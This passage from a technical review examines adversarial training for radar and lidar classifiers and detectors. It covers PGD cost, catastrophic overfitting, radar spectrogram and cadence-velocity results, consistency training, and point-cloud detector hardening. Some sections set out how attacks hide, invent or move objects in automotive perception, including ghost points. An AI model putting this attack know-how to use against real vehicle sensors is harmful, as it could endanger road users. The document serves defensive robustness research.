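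Step 5 depends on the kind of data. In a map of magnitudes from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.03, an empty cell at 0.01 can rise to 0.04 but fall only to 0. The real and imaginary parts of a complex spectrogram can be negative, so their limit has to be based on the largest value the receiver can produce.

Step 7 uses the altered maps as ordinary training data. Each update changes the weights, which makes perturbations computed for the old weights less effective, so the loop generates new ones every time. Training on a fixed set of adversarial maps would teach the network to resist those maps, but PGD could still find others that fool it.

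Many implementations also keep some unaltered maps in the loss:

loss = c · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − c) · J(θ, x + δ, y).

A larger c favours clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues train only on altered inputs, so c = 0. *DARD* (2025) gives 0.5 as the usual value for an early, FGSM-based version of the method. Zhou, Yu and colleagues add the adversarial spectrograms to the original training set, which amounts to a c above zero.

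The last choice is which epoch's weights to keep, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Robust accuracy on new data can peak and then decline as training continues. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes a gradual decline, called robust overfitting, from a sudden collapse that occurs in some versions of the method that use less computation. Clean accuracy may not reveal either problem, so Pan and Yao (2026) attack a separate validation set with ten-step PGD and keep the weights that score highest. Their *FastAT Benchmark* compares more than twenty training methods on photographs. For radar spectrograms, Czerkawski and colleagues keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss, but do not say whether they computed that loss on clean or attacked data.

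### Cost and the single-step shortcut

Each attack step requires one gradient computation, and the weight update requires another. Training with k attack steps therefore requires about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or about 21 times as much for the 20 steps that radar studies typically use.

Adversarial training is practical on small radar datasets. Czerkawski and colleagues train on about 876 recordings for at most 50 epochs, with 21 gradients per recording in each epoch, for a total of at most about 920,000 gradient computations. Eighteen epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, need about as many, although each photograph has only a tenth as many values as a spectrogram.

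The computing time for adversarial training becomes a problem with large collections of road data. Wong and colleagues reduce it by taking a single FGSM step from a random start, so an epoch takes only as much computation as two ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, their best single-step network classified 46% of images correctly under a 50-step PGD attack after 12 minutes of training. Training with seven PGD steps reached 51% in 69 minutes.

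The shortcut is fragile, as their variations on it show. The third column below follows from the start, the step size and the clipping.

| Start of δ | Step size | Average size of the final change | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | ε | ε | 0% |
| Random | ε | 0.75 ε | 44% |
| Random | 1.25 ε | 0.86 ε | 46% |
| Random | 2 ε | ε | 0% |

Training failed in both cases where the single step always ended at the edge of the perturbation budget. This fits the explanation in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that a random start matters mainly because it makes the perturbation smaller. The same study found that a random start does not reliably prevent the failure, which can occur even in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters.

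In this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, the network continues to resist the single-step attack it trains on but loses nearly all its resistance to PGD. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches to observe the collapse. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Someone watching only the training loss and clean accuracy would have thought training was going well.

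A weak test would not have revealed the problem either, because accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% after the collapse. The loss surface around each image had become so distorted that a few steps usually failed to find a perturbation that fooled the network, although a longer attack still succeeded.

Pan also found that a running average of the weights stayed robust throughout the collapse. The proposed remedy measures accuracy under ten-step PGD after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped too far below its best value. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs with it did. Those four reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding standard set of attacks, compared with 50.49% for multi-step PGD training with averaged weights in Pan and Yao's benchmark. The reset works only if the averaged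 weights stay robust, so it fails with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually loses robustness too.

These results all come from photographs. For radar data, they imply that single-step training needs a multi-step PGD test on held-out maps at least once per epoch. With a dataset as small as the one Czerkawski and colleagues use, it is simpler to train with the full PGD loop.

### Two networks trained on six activities

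Czerkawski and colleagues ran the most complete published test of adversarial training on radar spectrograms. They used a public dataset from the University of Glasgow in which volunteers walk, sit down, stand up, pick up an object, drink or fall. They summed each recording's echoes over range, computed the short-time Fourier transform with a 64-chirp window that moves 16 chirps at a time, and resized the result to 128 speeds by 128 time steps.

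The study used half of its 1,752 recordings for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter (438) for testing. The split preserved the proportions of the activities, but the study does not mention keeping each volunteer's recordings in a single set. If the same people appear in the training and test data, the clean accuracies are probably higher than they would be for new people.

Two convolutional networks, Model A and the smaller Model B, were each trained in four ways: on the ordinary data, PGD examples, recordings shifted slightly in time, and both PGD examples and time shifts. The test attack used 20 PGD steps with changes limited to ±0.1. A separate test shifted each recording by up to 20 time steps and counted the worst result.

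| Network | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Worst time shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| | PGD examples | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| | Time shifts | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| | Both | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Model B | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| | PGD examples | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| | Time shifts | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| | Both | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

After ordinary training, PGD caused an error on every test recording. After training on PGD examples, Model A correctly classified 20% of the attacked recordings and Model B 40%, but their accuracy on clean recordings fell by 7 and 5 percentage points, respectively.

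These gains are modest. If the activities were equally common, a classifier that always predicted "walking" would score about 0.17 under any attack on the input, and Model A's 0.20 is barely better. An attacker who has the weights still defeats Model B more than half the time.

Adding time shifts to the PGD examples raised Model A's clean accuracy to 0.90, above that of the ordinarily trained network, and its accuracy under PGD to 0.32. The same addition slightly lowered Model B's accuracy under PGD and left its clean accuracy unchanged. Time shifts alone reduced Model B's clean accuracy from 0.89 to 0.78, which Czerkawski and colleagues attribute to the model's limited capacity. Mądry and colleagues had found that robust image classifiers need more capacity than ordinary ones, but here the smaller network resisted PGD better in both adversarial schemes. Each result comes from a single trained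 network, so chance could account for some of these differences.

Random noise did not work in place of PGD examples. Czerkawski and colleagues regularised the networks by adding Gaussian noise with the same power as the signal to their input, but the ordinarily trained networks still fell to 0.00.

The time-shift results suggest that a network can misclassify a recording because of its timing, even without an attacker. For one recording of a person picking up an object, Model A favoured "sitting down" at shifts of 5, 9, 13 and 17 steps. The regular spacing suggests that the network had learned where features lie on the grid as well as what they look like. Czerkawski and colleagues state that one step is about 4 ms, or 8 ms for longer recordings. But Zhou, Yu and colleagues describe the recordings in this dataset as 10 seconds long, and dividing 10 seconds by the 148 steps used for the shift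 test gives about 68 ms per step. The shifts may therefore have been larger than stated.

Shifts in speed had a stronger effect. As Czerkawski and colleagues moved the same recording away from zero speed, both networks came to assign high confidence to walking, although the shape of the signature had not changed. Someone walking on a treadmill would present the opposite problem, since the legs move but the body has no overall speed. Adding speed shifts to the training data doesn't necessarily improve a network, because whether it should ignore overall speed depends on how the designer defines the activity.

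### Attacks computed on the other network

Czerkawski and colleagues also computed PGD examples on one network and tested them on the other. This represents an attacker who has the training data but not the weights.

| Attacked network | Its training | No attack | Substitute trained ordinarily | Substitute trained on PGD examples | Substitute trained on time shifts | Substitute trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
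| Model A | Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| | PGD examples | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| | Time shifts | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| | Both | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Model B | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| | PGD examples | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| | Time shifts | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| | Both | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

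Adversarial training helps much more when the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. Model A trained with both methods then scores at least 0.69, compared with 0.32 when the attacker has the weights. With ordinary training, its score can fall to 0.24.

The attack's effect depends heavily on how the substitute was trained. When Model A is trained with both methods, an attack lowers its accuracy by only 4 percentage points if the substitute had ordinary training, but by 21 points if the substitute trained on PGD examples. A plausible reason is that adversarial training removes a network's dependence on the most fragile patterns in the data, so perturbations aimed at those patterns no longer work. An attack built on an adversarially trained substitute has to alter sturdier patterns, which the target is more likely to rely on too. A black-box test that uses only ordinarily trained substitutes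 would therefore make this network look safer than it is.

A hardened substitute is sometimes the worse choice for the attacker. Against the ordinarily trained Model B, adversarial examples from the substitute trained on PGD examples lowered accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.80, while those from the substitute trained on time shifts lowered it to 0.25. An attacker who does not know how the target was trained would do best to try several substitutes.

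### The cadence-velocity diagram

A cadence-velocity diagram (CVD) shows how often each speed recurs, but not when. The software applies a Fourier transform along time to each speed's row of the spectrogram and keeps the magnitudes. The result has radial speed on one axis and repetition rate, or cadence, on the other. If a walker's legs reach 3 m/s once a second, the row for 3 m/s has a peak at 1 Hz.

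Removing the phase makes the diagram insensitive to timing. Shifting a row of N values by n steps multiplies its transform at position k by e^(−2πikn/N), which has magnitude 1, so the transform's magnitude doesn't change. This holds exactly only if the values that leave one end of the row re-enter at the other. A real shift brings new data into the window, which changes the magnitude slightly.

Czerkawski and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with CVDs as input.

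| Network | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Worst time shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| | PGD examples | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| | Time shifts | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| | Both | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Model B | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| | PGD examples | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| | Time shifts | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| | Both | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

After adversarial training, both networks classify about 80% of the attacked recordings correctly, and their accuracy on clean data hardly drops. Even the ordinarily trained networks are somewhat robust to PGD. Transferred attacks have little effect, and the lowest accuracy in any combination is 0.77.

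The difference between 0.27 and 0.62 for Model B should be interpreted with some caution. Time shifts barely change a CVD, so ordinary training and training on time shifts should produce similarly robust networks. The gap of 35 percentage points suggests that accuracy under PGD can vary widely between training runs. The results after adversarial training are much more consistent, between 0.80 and 0.81 in all four cases.

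CVDs do not give good clean accuracy on every task. When Zhou, Yu and colleagues gave them to a deeper network, clean accuracy fell from 95.8% to 93.5% on the Glasgow data and from 88.7% to 78.5% on 77 GHz recordings of swimmers. Each swimming clip has 20 frames of 128 chirps and, at 0.33 ms per chirp with no gaps between frames, lasts about 0.84 seconds. A CVD from such a short clip cannot separate repetition rates less than about 1.2 Hz apart, and many clips contain only part of a stroke. CVDs need recordings long enough for the movement to repeat, so they also suit a car poorly, because it has to react within a fraction of a second.

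### Whether ±0.1 means the same change in both inputs

The improvement from 0.40 to 0.80 under PGD is meaningful only if the attack was equally strong in both experiments. Czerkawski and colleagues transform the spectrogram into a CVD before it enters the network, but they do not say whether PGD altered the spectrogram or the resulting CVD. They also do not restate the ±0.1 limit for the CVD tests.

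PGD can alter a CVD much more by changing the spectrogram than by changing the CVD directly, even with the same limit per value. Take one row of a spectrogram with a constant value of 0.5 over 128 time steps. NumPy and PyTorch do not scale the forward Fourier transform by default, so the row produces a peak of 128 × 0.5 = 64. If PGD may change the real and imaginary parts of every spectrogram value by 0.1 each, it can alter this peak by up to 128 × 0.14 ≈ 18, or 28% of its height. If PGD may instead change the CVD values directly by 0.1, it can alter the peak by only 0.16%.

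The transform's scaling changes the second figure but not the first. Dividing the transform by √128 reduces the peak to 5.7, so a direct change of 0.1 is 1.8% of the peak. Dividing by 128 reduces the peak to 0.5, and the same change becomes 20%. The two budgets would be roughly comparable for such a peak only in this last case.

If PGD altered the spectrogram, the CVD's advantage is real and comes from discarding information that the attack had exploited. But if PGD altered the CVD directly, a weaker attack could explain much of the apparent robustness. One ordinarily trained network fell to 0.27, so the perturbations were not negligible, but they may still have been weaker than those applied to the spectrogram. A fair comparison would alter the same complex spectrogram in both cases and compute the gradient through the Fourier transform and the magnitude.

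Radar imaging researchers have faced the same choice. Majumder summarises a study from the 2020 IEEE Radar Conference that attacked one dataset by altering the finished radar images and another by altering the phase history, the recorded echoes used to form the images. For FMCW radar, the equivalent of altering the phase history would be to perturb the raw samples or the complex range-Doppler map and backpropagate the gradient through all later processing. The trained network would then learn from changes that can survive this processing, but not from everything a real transmitter can do.

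### Consistency training as an alternative loss

Consistency training penalises a network when its predictions differ between versions of the same recording, whereas the usual adversarial loss compares its prediction on an altered map with the correct label. *SecureSense* (Yang, Zou and Xie, 2022) applied consistency training to activity recognition with WiFi, so its results are evidence about wireless sensing but not about radar. The sensor was a pair of TP-Link routers working at 5 GHz, and the network used only the amplitude of the channel state information, which describes how a signal changes on its way from one router to the other.

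For each recording, the software makes one copy altered by FGSM and another with Gaussian noise. The network assigns probabilities to the activities for all three versions, and the software averages them into p̄. The extra loss is

L = (1/3) · [ D(p_original, p̄) + D(p_FGSM, p̄) + D(p_noise, p̄) ],

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose there are two activities, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.5 for the FGSM copy and 0.7 for the noisy copy. The average is 0.7, the three divergences are 0.116, 0.087 and 0, and L is 0.068. If the network gave 0.1 in all three cases, L would be zero even though every answer was wrong. The training loss therefore also includes the ordinary loss on the original recording, which is the only part that uses the label.

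Yang and colleagues argue that separate label-based losses for clean and altered recordings can pull the weights in different directions and make training unstable. Their method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. They tested it on 2,400 recordings of six activities, with these accuracies:

| Training | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.6% | 35.6% | 4.5% |
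| Clean and FGSM examples with the label loss | 98.1% | 93.9% | 58.3% |
| SecureSense | 98.1% | 98.5% | 80.3% |

SecureSense's advantage was larger when the network had to recognise 12 people by their walk. At ε = 0.1, it reached 89.0% accuracy. Training on clean and FGSM examples with the label loss reached 39.2%, which was lower than the 43.6% from ordinary training.

The tests used only Gaussian noise, FGSM and combinations of the two, all closely related to the training examples, and did not include PGD. The results cannot rule out catastrophic overfitting, because a network that has undergone it also scores well against FGSM. Accuracy was slightly higher under the weakest FGSM attack (98.9%) than on clean data (98.1%). Pan saw a much larger rise under weak attacks after a collapse, but the difference here is about four of 480 test recordings and may be chance.

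Other work on radio signals also suggests that single-step attacks are too weak a test. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) hardened a radio signal classifier and attacked it with perturbations 10 dB below the noise. The classifier's error rate was 8.5% higher under PGD than under a single-step attack.

SecureSense's results for its comparison methods are also inconsistent. With fixed attack strengths, training on clean and FGSM examples gave an average accuracy of 83% under FGSM, while training on clean and noisy examples gave 33%. When Yang and colleagues drew the strengths at random, the results almost reversed, to 43% and 84%. The two methods' labels may be swapped in one table, or the label-based training may have been too unstable for a fair comparison.

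The loss would also work with other attacks and sensors. A radar engineer could replace the FGSM copy with a PGD copy of a range-Doppler map and compare the result with ordinary PGD training at the same ε and number of steps. SecureSense does not show whether consistency training would still do better in that comparison.

### How much of the evidence comes from cars

No study published by late 2026 appears to have trained a classifier on PGD examples of automotive range-Doppler maps and then measured its accuracy under PGD. Hadad and colleagues attack automotive classifiers, but their classifiers take point clouds as input. Zhou, Wu and colleagues recommend attack-aware training for systems that combine cameras and radar, but do not try it. They also warn that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and that a trained network may still fail against a new kind of attack.

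The closest automotive work is Guesmi and Alouani's adversarial training on echoes from road users, but their radar sends ultra-wideband pulses and their network takes the echo waveform as input. Zhou, Yu and colleagues trained networks on adversarial spectrograms from the Glasgow data and from 77 GHz recordings of swimmers, and tested their robustness on simulated corruptions. The main results for PGD training on FMCW spectrograms therefore come from one dataset of indoor activities and one group's networks.

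The Glasgow radar works at 5.8 GHz, a wavelength of about 5.2 cm, so it isn't a millimetre-wave radar. At 77 GHz, the same movement causes a Doppler shift about 13 times larger. The Glasgow radar is also stationary and records one person indoors for several seconds, whereas a car's radar moves, receives echoes from several road users and roadside objects at once, and may have only a few frames in which to classify them. Adversarial training may well help automotive radar too, but the gain in robustness and the loss of clean accuracy could both be quite different.

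A first experiment on range-Doppler maps would need little computing power. Ozbulak and colleagues ran about 200 attack steps per second on gesture recordings of 50 maps, using one graphics card. At that speed, 20 steps for each of their 1,050 training recordings would take under two minutes per epoch, or about an hour and a half for 50 epochs, plus time for weight updates. Their larger networks would take several times as long. The recordings are of gestures, not traffic, but the experiment would at least show how PGD training works on sequences of range-Doppler maps from an FMCW radar.

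## Training object detectors and point-cloud networks

A classifier gives one label for a whole recording, so an attack either changes the label or fails. An object detector gives a list of boxes, each with a class, position, size, orientation and confidence score, and an attack can corrupt any of these values. Many detectors also take a point cloud as input, which has no fixed grid of cells to perturb. Both differences affect the inner step of adversarial training, which attacks the current network. Most of the evidence comes from lidar, which scans with a laser and produces far more points than radar.

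### Hiding, inventing and moving objects

A detector typically learns from a weighted sum of losses:

L = L_class + a · L_box + b · L_conf.

L_class penalises wrong classes, and L_box penalises errors in position, size and orientation. L_conf penalises low confidence at a real object and high confidence where there is no object. Some detectors merge L_conf with L_class.

An attacker can simply increase the whole sum. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, do this, with a penalty that keeps the change small. But the attack then goes wherever the sum grows fastest, which may not be the error that matters most on the road. The alternative is to choose one aim:

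| Aim | What the attack does to the detector's output |
|---|---|
| Hide an object | Lowers the confidence of every box that overlaps it |
| Invent an object | Raises the confidence of a box in an empty place |
| Move an object | Increases the position error while confidence stays high |

A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same car and keeps the most confident one. To hide the car, an attack has to suppress all of them, because if it suppresses only the most confident box, the detector keeps the next most confident one.

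Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, use attacks that lower a confidence score defined as

confidence = √(class probability × predicted overlap with the true box).

If a car's class probability stays at 0.9 but its predicted overlap falls from 0.9 to 0.02, its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.13. Chandorkar and colleagues count any confidence below 0.15 as a successful attack, so this car counts as missed even though the network still classifies it as a car. In their experiments, the detectors missed real objects far more often than they reported false ones. Among the objects still detected, box orientation degraded most, and a planner needs the orientation to predict where a car will go.

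The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), can hide the difference between these errors. It counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box reaches a threshold, often 0.7 for cars. Suppose an attack moves the predicted box of a car 4 m long and 2 m wide forward by 1 m. The boxes share 6 m² and together cover 10 m², so the overlap is 0.6. This counts as one missed car and one false car, although the detector found the car and misplaced it by a metre. A test of a hardened detector should therefore report missed objects, false objects and position errors separately. For training, one reasonable option is to draw one of the three aims at random for each batch.

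### A budget for each coordinate

A single perturbation limit ε makes little sense for a radar point's position, speed and echo strength, since ε = 0.1 would mean 10 cm, 0.1 m/s and 0.1 dB. Each coordinate needs its own limit and step size.

With the 1 GHz sweep and 128 chirps from the earlier example, the radar's range cells are 0.15 m apart and its speed cells 0.38 m/s apart. With eight receiving antennas half a wavelength apart, its angular resolution is about 14 degrees, or 7.5 m across the line of sight at a distance of 30 m. The radar can locate a single strong object much more precisely than that, but its sideways error still tends to be larger than its range error and grows with distance. Zhang and colleagues let each lidar point move up to 10 cm in any direction. For radar, a thin arc centred on the sensor would be a more realistic region of movement than this sphere.

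An attacker can also add or remove points, and these changes need separate limits. Zhang and colleagues remove up to 2% of a lidar scan, or add 164 points. In a radar frame of 200 points, 2% is four points, which may be all the points on a pedestrian. A limit on the number of points per object is more informative, especially if it is based on what the attacker's equipment can do. For example, one transmitter that copies the radar's chirp produces one ghost, which appears as one point or a few adjacent ones.

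The coordinates also constrain each other, so an attack that edits only the distance creates a point that the radar could not have produced from the received signal. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance. If an attack moves a point from 30 m to 90 m without changing the received power, the calculated radar cross-section must be 81 times (19 dB) larger.

### One range cell or 10 centimetres

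Suppose a radar always reports range as the centre of a range cell, and it places a point at 30.00 m, with neighbouring cells centred at 29.85 m and 30.15 m. An attack with a lidar-style budget of 10 cm moves the point to 30.10 m, a value that never occurs in real data. Rounding to the nearest cell centre gives 30.15 m, which exceeds the budget, while rounding down returns the point to 30.00 m. This budget therefore allows no valid change along the line of sight.

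Training on points whose range falls between two cells could do harm, because the network might learn to treat such a range as a sign of an attack. It could then score well on altered data without being any safer against a real attack signal.

A shift of exactly one cell corresponds physically to an extra delay of one nanosecond, which raises the beat frequency by 25 kHz. If the radar interpolates between cells, 30.10 m is also a valid value, and the budget should then come from the accuracy of the interpolation.

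Networks that combine several frames can also compare an object's movement between frames with its Doppler shift. With frames 50 ms apart, a ghost that recedes by one range cell per frame moves at 3 m/s, or about eight speed cells. If its Doppler shift still indicates a stationary object, the two are inconsistent. A valid training example would change both position and Doppler shift so that they agree.

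### Gradients through CFAR and voxels

PGD needs a gradient from the loss back to whatever the attacker controls. If the attacker controls the radio signal, that gradient must pass through the CFAR detector, which decides whether each cell becomes a point. In the earlier example, a target with power 12 passed a threshold of 10. Lowering its power to 11 leaves the point in place, so the gradient of that decision is zero and does not indicate that a larger reduction would delete the point.

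One workaround replaces the decision with a smooth function when computing gradients:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(P − αZ)/τ)),

where P is the cell's power, αZ is the threshold and τ sets the smoothness. With τ = 2, the target has s = 0.73. When a strong neighbour raises the threshold to 20, s falls to 0.02, and the gradient shows the attack that raising the neighbour is a way to remove the target. The actual training example should still pass through the real CFAR detector. Otherwise the network learns from points that are 73% present.

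Voxels, the small boxes that make up a three-dimensional grid, cause a similar problem inside the network. Many detectors begin by averaging the points in each voxel. If a voxel contains N points, each point receives the same gradient, 1/N of the gradient for the average, so the attack moves them all together. The gradient also doesn't account for the effect of a point crossing into another voxel.

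Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on SECOND, a lidar detector with voxels 5 cm wide and 10 cm high, using PGD with a 10 cm budget:

| Treatment of the shifted points | mAP under attack, as a share of clean mAP |
|---|---|
| They stay in their old voxels | 98.6% |
| The software assigns them to new voxels | 93.8% |
| The same, but the attack moves them against its own gradient | 70.8% |

Stepping against the gradient was a much more effective attack than following it. With 20 cm voxels, following the gradient was more effective, reducing mAP to 89.6% of its clean value, while stepping against it raised mAP slightly. Neither white-box attack is close to the worst case, because examples computed on PointRCNN, a detector that takes the points directly, reduced SECOND's mAP further, to 49.8%, without using SECOND's weights.

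In radar data, a voxel often contains a single point, so the shared gradient matters less. But a 15 cm range cell spans three 5 cm voxels, so almost every valid shift crosses a voxel boundary. Because there are few valid values, a search doesn't need gradients. If a pedestrian has four points, and each can stay in place or move one cell either way in range and in speed, there are nine options per point and 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations. That is too many to try at every training step, but few enough to try them all on a sample of test objects.

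### Attacks on radar networks without a tested defence

Adversarial research on automotive radar point clouds has so far dealt mainly with attacks. Hadad and colleagues built R-PointNet, a classifier that combines the points of a few frames, and attacked it with R-C&W, a radar-specific version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. On recorded measurements, the attack dramatically reduced the classifier's performance with changes too small to distinguish from ordinary data. They conclude that the field needs defences. R-PointNet classifies targets but does not output boxes, so the study does not show how such an attack would affect a radar detector.

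In *Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2023) attacked two kinds of activity classifier, one that takes voxels and one that takes heat maps. On average, over 90% of their attacks made the classifier predict the activity the researchers had chosen. If each voxel holds a count of points, an attack must round its changes to whole numbers, and a perturbation that works before rounding may fail afterwards.

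### Adversarial training of lidar detectors

Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed results on adversarial training of point-cloud detectors. They trained eight lidar detectors on KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes, using a single-step attack with a perturbation budget of 5 cm per point. They tested the detectors against a stronger attack, with 40 PGD steps and a budget of 10 cm. The table gives mAP on clean and attacked data for five of the detectors.

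| Detector | Input | Ordinary training, clean / attacked | Adversarial training, clean / attacked | Balanced version, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Voxels | 69.6 / 49.3 | 65.6 / 85.0 | 70.4 / 77.3 |
| PDV | Voxels | 75.9 / 46.8 | 71.7 / 87.6 | 74.3 / 76.6 |
| PointPillars | Vertical columns | 67.2 / 4.9 | 64.7 / 47.2 | 65.2 / 44.9 |
| 3DSSD | Points | 71.5 / 13.6 | 69.9 / 34.7 | 71.3 / 31.8 |
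| PointRCNN | Points | 72.6 / 10.5 | 70.9 / 38.4 | 72.3 / 35.2 |

The gains for the last three detectors are believable. These detectors still lose a substantial part of their accuracy under attack, but much less than before, and they score about two points lower on clean data.

After adversarial training, SECOND and PDV score suspiciously well on attacked data. Their scores are far higher than on clean data, so the perturbation is helping them. A likely reason is that the attack uses the true boxes to compute its gradient, so the shifted points contain information about where those boxes are, which a network can learn to use during training. The unreliable gradients of voxel detectors may add to the effect. Adversarial examples generated against PointRCNN would be a better test, but Zhang and colleagues report results for the adversarially trained detectors only under the kinds of attack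 used in training.

The balanced version in the last column weights the clean and adversarial losses according to how hard each currently is. It first turns the two losses into shares p with a softmax, so that the smaller loss gets the larger share. Each loss then gets the weight

w = −(1 − p)² · log p + 0.5,

and the software rescales the two weights to add up to 1. If the clean loss is 1 and the adversarial loss is 2, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the final weights are 0.30 and 0.70. For PDV, simply adding the two losses gave 73.6 on clean and 72.5 on attacked data. The balanced version improved on both, although its attacked score is again suspiciously higher than its clean one.

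Training against added points made the two detectors that take points directly perform much worse. PointRCNN's clean mAP fell from 72.6 to 36.9, and its mAP under attack fell from 56.8 to 30.4. With the balanced version, they fell only to 63.1 and 54.5. During training, the added points could move only 5 cm from their starting positions, while the attacked scores for the ordinary detectors match those that Zhang and colleagues give for a limit of 1 m. This mismatch may explain why the training failed to help, but not why it halved the clean score. A curriculum, which starts with a small budget and gradually enlarges it, might make such training more stable. Ghost points are a realistic attack on radar, so this result is a good reason to check clean accuracy separately for each kind of change.

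Zhang and colleagues also tried transforming the input just before detection. Rotating the point cloud by 22.5 degrees raised PointPillars from 7.3% of its clean mAP to 59.5%. When the attacker computed the perturbation on the rotated cloud, the figure dropped back to 7.7%. A radar defence that changes coordinates or adds noise at run time also needs to be tested against perturbations computed with that defence in place.

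### Why voxels and pillars give conflicting results

PointPillars divides the scene into vertical columns, or pillars, instead of small boxes. This suits radar, which often measures height poorly or not at all. Results from lidar studies conflict on whether pillars also make a detector more robust.

Chandorkar and colleagues compared two voxel detectors and two pillar detectors on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The table shows how much of their average precision for cars the detectors lost.

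| Detector | Input | Shifted points | Removed points | Added points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Voxels | 65.5% | 15.1% | 3.9% |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxels | 38.9% | 20.6% | 7.8% |
| PillarNeSt | Pillars | 20.2% | 24.6% | 32.2% |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 10.0% | 25.9% | 85.4% |

The voxel detectors were most vulnerable to shifted points, and the pillar detectors to added ones. Chandorkar and colleagues attribute this to the pillar detectors' coarser grid, which absorbs small shifts but lets a few new points change a whole column. Shifts generally harmed detection of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists more than detection of cars, and CenterPoint lost 85.8% of its precision on these three classes.

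Zhang and colleagues found almost the opposite for PointPillars, which kept only 7% of its mAP when the attack shifted points but 90% when it added them. The two studies used different datasets and attacks. Zhang and colleagues increased the whole detection loss, while Chandorkar and colleagues lowered the confidence score. Neither ranking is a good reason to choose pillars for a radar detector.

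PointPillars normally describes each point by its coordinates and its offsets from the pillar's centre and from the average of the pillar's points. When Zhang and colleagues removed those offsets, the detector kept 64% of its mAP under the same shift attack, up from 7%. A pillar in a sparse radar cloud may contain only one or two points, so moving one point changes the average a lot. Removing the offsets is therefore worth testing on radar too.

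### Random changes to radar points

Random augmentation takes less computation than adversarial training because it needs no gradients to generate perturbations. It deletes some points, moves others slightly and adds false ones. In *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera-Radar Datasets*, Morales and Habibi (2025) base the deletions and shifts on how a radar degrades as its signal-to-noise ratio falls. Their noise level runs from 0% to 100%, which corresponds to a drop in that ratio of 0 to 10 dB.

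For dropout, they estimate the relative strength of each echo as σ/r⁴, where σ is the radar cross-section and r the range. They treat the weakest point in the frame as the detection limit. They then reduce all strengths by the chosen loss, add a random term, and delete every point that falls below the limit. With a 10 dB loss, an object that was just detectable at 100 m is detectable only up to about 56 m. The procedure removes fewer than 10 points at low noise levels and can remove more than 60 at the highest. Deleting points at random would instead remove near and far objects equally often.

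Morales and Habibi add jitter as random errors in range, angle and speed. The errors grow with 1/√SNR, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, so a loss of 10 dB makes them about 3.2 times larger. For this step they take SNR as proportional to the cross-section σ alone and ignore the range r, so a pedestrian at 80 m gets the same jitter as one at 10 m. Under their own dropout rule, the echo at 80 m is 4,096 times weaker, so the errors should be 64 times larger. Using σ/r⁴ in both steps could correct this.

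They also add zero to four ghost points per frame, with the number drawn at random regardless of the noise level. Each ghost gets a random position within the radar's field of view, no more than 10 m beyond the farthest real point, because an isolated ghost would be too easy to spot. Its velocity comes from a real point in the frame, projected onto the new line of sight. Its cross-section is drawn from the frame's distribution, with a preference for low values. These random ghosts imitate multipath reflections, whereas an attacker would put a ghost where it does the most harm and might keep it there for many frames.

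Morales and Habibi used the data to train a network that estimates the noise level, but they did not train a detector. For radar, the network chose the right level out of eleven in 20.8% of cases, compared with 9% for guessing. No one has tested whether the augmentation makes a radar detector more robust.

Lidar results suggest that random changes to the training data do little against a deliberate attack. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors with a mixture of dropout, noise, sparser sampling and parts swapped between objects. The average share of mAP that the detectors kept rose only from 47.3% to 47.9% when the attack shifted points, and from 62.3% to 63.5% when it removed them. Adversarial examples helped more against natural faults than these random changes helped against attacks. After balanced training against removed points, the SECOND detector gained 3.1 points of mAP when some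 laser beams were missing.

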